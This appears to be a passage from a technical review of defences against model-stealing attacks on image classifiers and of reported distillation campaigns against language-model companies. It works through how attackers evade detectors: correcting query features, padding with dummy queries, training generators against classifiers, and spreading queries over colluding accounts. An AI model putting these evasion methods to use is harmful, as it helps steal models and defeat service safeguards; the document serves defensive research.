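The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class. With a single feature, the distance formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose that cats in the training data have an average feature value of 0 and a spread of 1. An account's window holds 48 supposed cats with an average of 2 and a spread of 1, and 16 ships that match the training data exactly. The cats have a distance of $2^2+0^2=4$ and the ships a distance of 0, so the score is $(48\times4+16\times0)/64=3$. If the values follow a bell curve, one cat with a value of 2 would be unremarkable, because about one in twenty cat images from honest users lies at least that far from the average.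 But the average of 48 such images would hardly ever stray beyond 0.5, so the window reveals a pattern that no single query could.

If the score is too high, the service returns a random label. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy fell from 91.12% to 10.46% for DFME and from 89.01% to 10.86% for the hard-label version of DFMS, both about the same as guessing. The victim lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.09 percentage points on any of five datasets. D-ADD needs no examples of attacks and adds less than 5 milliseconds to each query.

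The next table compares these systems on DFME with soft labels. It includes MeCo, which defends against data-free attacks by retraining the victim model, without trying to detect attackers.

| Defence | Tested by | Undefended clone | Defended clone | Benign accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation | Yang and colleagues | 88.10% | 82.02% | 0.92 points |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Gurve and colleagues | 88.4% | 14.0% | 18.3 points |
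| MisGUIDE | Gurve and colleagues | 88.4% | 22.5% | 3.7 points |
| MeCo | Mei and colleagues | 91.12% | 77.25% | – |
| D-ADD | Mei and colleagues | 91.12% | 10.46% | 0 |
| Model-Guardian | Yang and colleagues | 88.10% | 11.81% | 0 |

Adaptive Misinformation looks almost useless in one test and very strong in the other, probably because of the detector's threshold. A strict threshold misleads nearly every attacker but also many customers, and loosening it means fewer of both are misled. A single pair of numbers therefore shows little about how well such a defence works. Yang's comparison might have looked quite different if every defence had been allowed to lose, say, four points of benign accuracy.

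The 18.3-point loss is somewhat doubtful because it is based on a victim accuracy of 77.2%. Mei and colleagues list the same figure as the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 clone under Adaptive Misinformation, in an attack with real photographs. This may be a coincidence, or one paper may have reported clone accuracy as victim accuracy by mistake.

D-ADD's result is the best evidence that detection can defeat these attacks without cutting off the attacker, who can keep querying and still learns nothing. Model-Guardian keeps the correct top class in its answers to flagged queries, so it has to close the account before the attacker collects too many answers. Random labels remove the need for a query limit, but they are worse for any honest customer who receives them.

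### What a mistake costs the customer

Reverse Sigmoid and MAD introduce small errors for all users. On CIFAR-10, they misclassify an additional 373 and 38 of every 10,000 benign images, respectively. The remaining answers keep the right class but have distorted probabilities. A customer who only sorts photographs by class might never notice, but one who relies on the probabilities would be affected on every query.

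MisGUIDE causes about 370 wrong classes per 10,000 pictures, much like Reverse Sigmoid, but they fall on the customers whose pictures look unusual. D-ADD's errors are more concentrated still. As long as an honest account's window looks suspicious, D-ADD answers all its queries at random, and on CIFAR-10 nine out of ten answers will be wrong. The customer gets no warning, since a random label looks like any other.

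The reported loss of zero does not rule this out, because Mei and colleagues measured it on test pictures from the victim's own dataset. In a separate detection test, honest users of the CIFAR-10 classifier sent photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection. With a threshold that accepted 95% of these honest queries, D-ADD let through only 1% to 2% of the malicious ones, but the other 5% of honest queries would have received random labels. For a handwritten-digit classifier whose honest users sent digits from a different source, D-ADD let through 8% to 14% of malicious queries at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

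A single mistake by Model-Guardian does less harm, because a wrongly flagged picture still gets the right top class. But a customer loses access altogether if more than half of their pictures are flagged. Benign accuracy cannot reflect this loss of access, because the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 pictures and the service never closes an account before 50,000 queries. A customer who is refused at least knows that something is wrong and can ask the service to check the account, whereas a customer who receives random labels may act on them.

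## Tests against attackers who change their queries

The six unseen attacks in Model-Guardian's tests were not designed to evade its detector. An adaptive attacker knows how a detector works and changes the queries until they pass. A high detection rate on ordinary attacks doesn't show how much the queries would have to change. Image forensics gives some reason for caution. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found that invisible changes to fake pictures greatly reduced the accuracy of detectors that work by rebuilding a picture, and that changes aimed at one such detector also fooled others.

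Few detectors of model stealing have been tested against adaptive attackers. Yao and colleagues tested FDINet against two kinds. Yang and colleagues report no attack optimised against Model-Guardian's detector, and the only evasion they discuss is splitting queries across several accounts.

### Correcting a query's features

In the first adaptive test, called feature correction, the attacker tries to reduce the distance from the training data that FDINet measures. The attacker makes small changes to each finished query so that the query's features resemble those of a training picture. The attacker can't see the victim's layers, so it computes the features with a freely available network, VGG11 or ResNet-50. In this test the attacker also has a few of the victim's training pictures, which a data-free attacker would not have.

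The table shows FDINet's detection rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent. They count batches, apparently of 50 queries.

| Attack | What it sends | Unaltered | Corrected with VGG11 | Corrected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Generated pictures | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DaST | Generated pictures | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| JBA | Altered copies of real pictures | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.6 |
| T-RND | Altered copies of real pictures | 93.1 | 93.1 | 93.3 |
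| Knockoff | Real photographs | 80.3 | 51.3 | 32.1 |
| ActiveThief | Real photographs | 82.0 | 64.0 | 43.3 |

Correction helped both attacks that send real photographs, but neither of the two data-free attacks. Yao and colleagues call the decrease in detection slight, but a fall from 80% to 32% is large. The photographs come from a collection that overlaps with CIFAR-10, so a small change may be enough to bring them close to the training pictures, while DFME's queries start much further away. With traffic signs, correction didn't help even the attackers who sent real photographs, and FDINet still caught at least 99.6% of their batches.

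A detector that flags 32% of an attacker's batches could still expose the attacker. At that rate, 50,000 queries produce about 321 flagged batches out of 1,000, compared with about 28 for an average honest customer in the same test. A service that counted flags over a whole account could easily tell the two apart, unless the false flags fell mostly on a few honest customers, as FDINet's seem to.

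The 100% for DFME may not hold against a more determined attacker, who would train the generator itself to avoid detection. In this test, the attacker disguised the queries only after the generator had made them. Yao and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of clones trained on corrected queries, so it is unclear whether the photographs that got past FDINet were still as useful to the attacker.

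### Hiding queries among harmless ones

In the second test, the attacker adds harmless dummy queries until FDINet accepts each batch of 50. Juuti's group had proposed this method of evasion in its work on PRADA. On CIFAR-10, hiding 50,000 DFME queries took 163,709 dummies, and hiding 50,000 DaST queries took 89,221. Over six attacks and four classifiers, the total number of queries rose to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original number. (The paper prints these totals as if they were increases, so its "+427%" for DFME means 4.27 times as many queries.)

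The dummies were benign samples, the kind of picture that the service expects. A data-free attacker has none, and an attacker with many could train the clone on them directly. Dummies are therefore a more realistic option against FDINet for attackers who already have some suitable data.

Model-Guardian may be easier to evade in this way. It looks for a generator's traces, so any photographs that the detector accepts would do as dummies, whatever they show. Its published figures allow a rough estimate of the price. With a detection rate of 98.4% for DFME, a false positive rate of 4.1% and a cut-off at 50% flagged, an account that sends a share $s$ of generated queries stays open as long as

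$$0.984\,s+0.041\,(1-s)\le 0.5,$$

which gives $s\le 0.487$. The attacker would need slightly more than one photograph for each generated query, about doubling the total.

The service would still alter nearly all the answers to the generated queries. But altered answers alone left DFME's clone at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 11.8% under the complete system. An attacker who added dummy queries could therefore undo much of the protection by sending about twice as many queries. Closing accounts when 10% of their queries are flagged, instead of 50%, would raise the attacker's total to about 16 times the original number of queries, but it would also increase the risk to honest customers.

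### Queries that look natural from the start

The DiMEx attack, from a January 2026 preprint, uses a diffusion model to make natural-looking pictures from the first query, so it doesn't need to disguise its queries afterwards. On CIFAR-10, Thesia and Suthar report that a DiMEx clone agreed with the victim on 41.5% of pictures after 2,000 hard-label queries, compared with 25.1% for DFME. After 100,000 queries, DFME was slightly ahead, with 85.2% against 83.1%. Natural queries therefore seem to help most at the beginning of an attack, which matters if a service closes accounts early. The exact numbers are doubtful, since the paper's DFME results are far better than those of most other groups.

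Thesia and Suthar tested several defences against DiMEx on CIFAR-10, including their own, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), which combines two checks.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost by honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| KNN filtering, which uses a query's nearest neighbours | 68.2% | 3.5% | 27.0 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
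| HSE, agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| HSE, direction check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| HSE, both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

The paper doesn't define attack success. It is probably a measure of how well the clone copies the victim. It can't be the share of queries that get past the defence, because that would be 100% with no defence. However, the 84.9% matches none of the agreement rates the paper lists for DiMEx on CIFAR-10. It does match the rate for another attack, BESA, after 100,000 hard-label queries.

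Thesia and Suthar conclude that attacks like DiMEx make traditional out-of-distribution defences obsolete, but their evidence is weak. PRADA does badly even on data-free attacks whose queries look nothing like photographs, so its failure against DiMEx may have nothing to do with how natural the queries look. The experiment also left out FDINet, SAME and every gradient-based detector. Model-Guardian's gradient-based detector did well on batches of pictures from older diffusion models, so it might catch DiMEx too.

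### How HSE works

The first check in HSE compares the victim with several smaller models, each trained on part of the victim's training data. For a query $x$, the service computes the share of the $N$ smaller models $S_i$ that choose the same top class as the victim $V$:

$$C(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max V(x)=\arg\max S_i(x)\big].$$

DiMEx looks for pictures that are hard for the victim to classify, because these show where one class ends and another begins. Models trained on different data should place those boundaries slightly differently, so they should often disagree about such a picture. HSE scores each query by the fraction of smaller models that agree with the victim (0.8 if four of five agree) and flags the query if the score is below a threshold. An honest customer's blurred or ambiguous photograph could also get a low score.

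The second check looks at the order of the queries. The service takes the features $h_t$ that the victim computes for query $t$ just before its final layer, and treats the change from one query to the next, $v_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$, as a step. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between successive steps,

$$\cos(v_t,v_{t+1})=\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|},$$

and averages it over a window of recent queries. The cosine is 1 if both steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if the second reverses the first. Thesia and Suthar assume that honest traffic resembles a random walk, with an average near 0, and that an attacker who keeps improving the queries moves in a steady direction and produces a positive average.

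The assumption about honest traffic is wrong if, as they also say, honest queries are independent of each other. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the features. The two steps share the picture $h_t$, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v_t\cdot v_{t+1}]=\mathbb{E}[(h_t-h_{t-1})\cdot(h_{t+1}-h_t)]=-\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|v_t\|^2=2\sigma^2.$$

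With many features, the typical cosine is therefore about $-\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2)=-0.5$. Geometry gives the same value. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated pictures lie at roughly equal distances from each other, so any three form a nearly equilateral triangle. Going from the first to the second and on to the third means turning by 120°, and the cosine of 120° is −0.5. A cosine of 0 would require a random walk, in which each picture is the previous one plus an independent change, and customers who upload unrelated photographs don't produce such a sequence.

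This mistake partly helps the defender, because honest traffic lies further from a steadily moving attacker than the paper assumes. But a threshold set slightly above 0 would pass an account with an average of −0.1, which would be very unusual for independent uploads. The service should set its threshold from the traffic it receives. That traffic may include customers whose pictures are not independent, such as frames from a video of a passing car, and their steps could look much like an attacker's.

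It is also unclear why DiMEx should produce a positive average. DiMEx sends groups of small variations on the same picture. If the variations within a group are independent, the same calculation again gives about −0.5. The measured results suggest that the direction check works, but the paper's explanation is incomplete. SEAT, which looks for near-copies, would have been a useful comparison.

The two checks seem to catch partly different queries. If each check reduced the attack's success by the same proportion when combined as it does alone, the two together would leave about 27%, but the reported figure is 21.6%. Thesia and Suthar did not test HSE against an attacker who knows about it. The direction check, which accounts for more of the reduction, depends on the order in which queries arrive, which the attacker can partly control.

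### Generators trained to fool detectors

The adaptive attackers discussed so far leave the generator unchanged. If attackers trained it against a detector, the generator's artifacts might disappear, or new ones might replace them. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, studied this with StyleGAN2 and pictures of faces. They trained classifiers to recognise the fakes, trained new generators from scratch to fool those classifiers, trained new classifiers on the new fakes, and so on for five rounds. The generators in each round had to fool a classifier from every earlier round.

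| Round | Fakes caught by the first classifiers | Fakes caught by new classifiers | Image quality (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 36.62 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 95.7% | 36.67 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 93.1% | 36.39 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 85.8% | 36.83 |

The first classifiers became useless after one round, while picture quality stayed the same. But the new generators also left artifacts, and generators trained independently in the same round left largely the same ones, so a new classifier could recognise pictures from generators it had not seen. The falling rates in the third column suggest that this may become harder with time.

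The new classifiers from rounds 1 to 4 caught less than 1% of the original generators' fakes, so a defender would have to keep every old classifier running and accept the extra false positives.

A generator that fools one type of classifier may not fool another. When Pathak and Dufour trained generators against a ResNet-50, other ResNet-50s caught only 5% of the fakes, but Inception-v3 classifiers, which have a different design, caught 51%. Model-Guardian uses ResNet-50 for all three of its classifiers, so mixing designs might make the system harder to fool.

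A small generator of handwritten digits was much worse than StyleGAN2 at evading detection. It learned to fool the classifier it was trained against, but separately trained classifiers still detected its images. When the researchers put more weight on fooling the classifier, the generator produced almost the same stroke every time. The generators in DFME and similar attacks are also small, and a clone would learn little from nearly identical images. But those generators don't have to produce convincing digits, so they are freer to change their queries.

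Newer work with diffusion models also finds that artifacts shrink but persist. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-image system by rewarding it for images that two detectors classified as real. The average "real" score from Effort, a detector not used in training, rose from 14.9 to 31.7 out of 100, and to 38.4 when a language model also rewrote the prompts. The score from GPT-5, when prompted to look for visible flaws, rose from 43.0 to 92.8. The images looked far more convincing, but Effort still rated most of them as likely fakes.

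Defenders can use the same method. *Where Detectors Fail* describes a system that steers a diffusion model towards pictures its detector misses, then retrains the detector on them. The first round raised average accuracy over seven collections by 14.6 points, and the next two added only 1.3 and 0.7. Pictures steered against three detectors largely overlapped, so one detector may be enough to find most of the weak spots. This seems more hopeful for defenders than Pathak and Dufour's results, but the system starts from an existing generator and keeps the new pictures close to that generator's usual output, a restriction an attacker might not accept. The retrained ResNet-50 detector also still scored only 49.4% on pictures from BigGAN, no better than guessing.

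None of these studies trained a generator against a gradient-based detector. Doing so in the ordinary way would be hard with Model-Guardian, because the attacker needs to know how a slight change to a picture changes the detector's verdict. Model-Guardian's gradient map changes almost only when one of the discriminator's units switches on or off, so most slight changes to a picture have little or no effect on it. An attacker could still learn by trial and error which queries pass, and Model-Guardian's flattened answers would make this easier because they are conspicuous.

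## Error rates on live services and theoretical limits

Yang and colleagues measured their detector's error rates on equal numbers of attack and honest queries. On a live service, nearly all queries may be honest, and the same error rates would then make a larger share of the detector's alarms false.

### How often a flag is right

Let $\pi$ be the share of queries that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false positive rate. The share of flagged queries that really are malicious is

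$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)\,a}.$$

Averaged over the seven attacks, Model-Guardian's detector flags $d=94.92\%$ of malicious queries and $a=4.12\%$ of honest ones. Suppose one query in a thousand is malicious. Out of a million queries, the detector would flag about 949 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 41,159 of the 999,000 honest ones, so about 2% of the flagged queries would be malicious.

| Share of queries that are malicious | Share of flags that are right |
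|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 20% | 85.2% |
| 50%, as in the laboratory test | 95.8% |

A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every malicious query, only 2.4% of the flags in the first row would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or 1/43 of its measured value.

The figure of one attack query in a thousand is an assumption, as no service seems to have published the real share, which would also change over time. If an attacker sends 20 million queries while honest customers send 80 million, attack queries make up a fifth of the traffic and most flags are correct. When nobody is attacking, every flag is wrong, and the service still flattens the probabilities in about one in 24 of its answers to honest customers.

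### Counting over an account

The service closes an account when its total reaches 25,000 flags, and this total is much more reliable than a single flag. An honest customer who sends 50,000 pictures would have about 2,060 of them flagged, while an attacker who sends as many would have about 47,460 flagged. If the detector's mistakes were independent, the honest total would typically vary by only about 44, so chance errors would almost never close an honest account. Even at a false positive rate of 16%, roughly what Li's group found when it re-tested LGrad against newer generators, the honest customer would have 8,000 flags, still far below the threshold.

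If the detector's mistakes were independent, the service wouldn't need to wait for 50,000 queries. After 20 pictures, the detector would have flagged more than ten from nearly every attacker, and the chance of its flagging that many from an honest customer would be less than one in ten billion. Waiting longer makes sense only if false flags cluster, as FDINet's seem to. The longer wait then protects a customer who starts with an unusual batch of pictures and later sends ordinary ones.

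It does not protect a customer whose pictures are always unusual. After 50,000 queries, the outcome depends almost entirely on that customer's own false positive rate, not on the average over all customers. A customer with a rate of 30% keeps the account, and one with 60% loses it.

The problem of rare attacks can therefore recur when a service flags accounts instead of single pictures. Suppose a service has 10,000 large customers, one of whom is an attacker, and one honest customer in a thousand mostly sends pictures of a kind the detector flags. The service would close about eleven accounts, ten of them honest. Its staff could check eleven accounts by hand before closing them, which would be impractical for 41,159 single pictures.

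### What the thresholds assume

The earlier calculation for an attacker who hides DFME queries among photographs also works for other thresholds. With the detector's average rates, the service closes an account when

$$0.9492\,s+0.0412\,(1-s)>K,$$

where $s$ is the generated share of the account's queries and $K$ is the threshold for the flagged share. With $K=50\%$, this requires $s>50.5\%$. The rule thus assumes that generated pictures make up just over half of an attacker's traffic.

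| Threshold $K$ | Generated share at which the account closes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% |

An honest customer loses access when their own false positive rate exceeds $K$, so with a threshold of 5% the average honest customer would be close to losing access. Yang and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 50%.

The calculation above suggests that waiting for 1,000 queries would be plenty if customers' pictures did not differ much. Measuring how much they differ requires real traffic.

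Yang and colleagues describe the count as cumulative. If it starts when the account opens, an account that has sent a million legitimate queries could send about a million generated ones before more than half of its queries were flagged. A sliding window over recent queries, such as the one in D-ADD, would prevent this.

Yang and colleagues admit they cannot stop colluding accounts. An attacker with 20 million queries would need only 401 accounts to keep each one below 50,000. The service would then never apply its rule for closing accounts, and only the altered answers would still hinder the clone.

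### Honest customers who send generated pictures

Model-Guardian treats a generated picture as a sign of an attack because, Yang and colleagues write, benign users send "natural, real data". They do not test this premise, and no one seems to have published how many generated, edited or heavily compressed pictures honest customers send to image classifiers. Some customers surely send them. For example, a shop that sorts its product pictures may have made a few with an image generator, and a website that screens uploads has to classify whatever its users post.

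For these customers, the detection rate on generated pictures becomes a false positive rate. If a share $q$ of a customer's pictures is generated and the detector recognises a share $g$ of those, it flags

$$q\,g+0.0412\,(1-q)$$

of the customer's queries. The value of $g$ for current generators is uncertain. The table therefore uses three values, from LGrad's lowest rate on newer generators in Li's re-test (about 30%) to roughly Model-Guardian's batch rates on older ones (95%).

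| Generated share of an honest customer's pictures | Flagged if $g=30\%$ | Flagged if $g=75\%$ | Flagged if $g=95\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 9.3% | 18.3% | 22.3% |
| 60% | 19.6% | 46.6% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 30% | 75% | 95% |

A customer who sends a few generated pictures would not lose their account under the 50% rule, but the pictures could double the number of altered answers. A customer who works mainly with generated pictures would keep access only if the detector were weak, so improving the detector on modern generators would hurt this customer. A service could exempt such customers after checking who they are, but an attacker who obtained an exemption could query freely.

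Model-Guardian's error rate on edited photographs is harder to predict. Many phones and editing programs sharpen, denoise or enlarge pictures, sometimes with neural networks that contain up-sampling layers of their own. Nobody seems to have tested it on such pictures.

For compression there is some indirect evidence. LGrad's accuracy on JPEG-compressed pictures appeared to be only about 52.7%. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake pictures, accuracy is $(d+1-a)/2$, so

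$$d-a=2\times0.527-1=5.4\%.$$

LGrad therefore flagged compressed fakes only about five percentage points more often than compressed photographs. The accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether both rates were high or both were low. If both were high, the detector would wrongly flag many honest customers who upload compressed photographs. If both were low, it would miss most compressed fakes. Yang and colleagues report no separate result for compressed queries.

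### What theory rules out

A simple limit applies to every detector, however it works. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest queries and $Q$ that of the attacker's queries. A detector flags some set $A$ of possible pictures, so its detection rate is $Q(A)$, its false positive rate is $P(A)$, and

$$d-a=Q(A)-P(A)\le\max_{B}\,\big[Q(B)-P(B)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. If the attacker's queries have the same distribution as honest users' queries, every detector flags both equally often, however many queries it counts.

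People who copy language models can already come close to this case. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign developers buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. The queries in such logs are honest, so they contain no traces of stealing for a detector to find. The same would be true if someone bought pictures from a classifier's customers, along with the classifier's answers.

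When the two distributions differ, a detector could in principle separate them, but doing so may require infeasible computation. Karchmer (2023) studied this in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. An observational defence tries to tell from the distribution of a client's queries whether the client is copying the model. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it stops clients who would otherwise copy it.

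Karchmer's theorem states that no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. Such a tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time. The problem is to recover a hidden string of bits from many slightly unreliable equations about it. Cryptographers widely believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

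The theorem rules out a general guarantee for such defences, because some efficient attacker could always disguise the queries well enough. It does not establish that anyone can disguise queries to a photograph classifier, because deep image classifiers are not small decision trees and photographs have far more structure than the random bits that honest clients send in this setting. Nor does it make DFME and the other published attacks harder to detect, since their queries plainly differ from photographs. The theorem does not cover evidence outside the queries, such as payment details, or defences that alter every customer's answers without trying to tell customers apart.

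Another kind of limit concerns the number of answers an owner can release. *OML* (2024), which deals with ways for owners to distribute models and still control their use, includes a theorem that perfect security is impossible against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. A further theorem gives a cap. To resist copying to within an error $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, the owner must release fewer than

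$$N<c\,\frac{h+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers, where $h$ measures the complexity of the model and $c$ is a constant. Halving the error that an attacker may reach quadruples the cap. Colluding accounts can pool their answers, so the cap should apply to all of them together.

The formula is little use for choosing a threshold such as 50,000. ResNet-34, the network that Model-Guardian protects, has about 21 million parameters. If $h$ is about that large and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the cap is about 8.4 billion times the unspecified constant. DisGUIDE needed only 20 million queries to come within two points of the victim's accuracy. The theorem also assumes independent queries from a fixed distribution, but a data-free attacker chooses queries to suit the current clone.

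### What AI companies report

No company seems to have published an account of data-free attacks on a commercial image classifier, and no one seems to have published a test of Model-Guardian or competing methods on recorded customer traffic. The nearest public evidence comes from companies that sell access to large language models. Competitors can copy these models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

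In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single prompt often looked harmless, but a pattern emerged when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also noticed coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and it used IP addresses and request metadata to identify who was behind the accounts.

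OpenAI describes a similar approach in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), which reports attempts to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The investigation started from a pattern in the prompts. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with the pattern in two days, and OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls. Its later *Combatting adversarial distillation* also lists classifiers and API protections. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

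The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend much the same signals in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They advise companies to look for anomalous prompts, accounts and networks, for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. They also advise companies to share their findings, because copiers spread their traffic over several providers and resellers, some of which hide users' metadata.

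None of these accounts involves image artifacts, which is unsurprising because most of the queries were presumably text. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign also targeted computer vision, so the queries may have included images, but Anthropic does not mention checking images for traces of a generator.

The campaigns also show how thinly an attacker can spread queries. One episode in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed customer requests through a proxy network for ten days.

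| Campaign | Queries | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot's proxy network | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Requests for hidden reasoning, reported by OpenAI | 16,000 | over 4,000 | under 4 |

A rule that flags an account only after 50,000 queries would have missed the average account in every row. Someone copying an image classifier would need more queries, because a list of ten probabilities carries much less information than a long written answer. But 24,000 accounts could split 20 million queries into about 830 each.

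None of these sources gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for copying. A detection rate would be hard to measure, since a company can't count the campaigns it never noticed. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure also covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists distillation among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but gives no number. It also says that customers pay for requests refused in these categories.

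The companies' claims about who was responsible are also difficult to check. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, so it had a political interest in publicising them. These points cast little doubt on the signals, which are ordinary tools for detecting fraud.

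Researchers who study text-to-image services are more sceptical about detection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPID* that copiers are hard to distinguish from normal users unless they copy on an industrial scale, and that false positives would harm ordinary users. They propose altering every picture the service returns instead. They base their argument against detection on reasoning and earlier papers, not on traffic measurements.

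Companies also disagree with the agencies about what to do with suspicious requests. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic at first altered the answers without notice, then apologised after researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to a weaker model and lets users see that it has done so. Three months later, the three agencies recommended subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, and warned that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.
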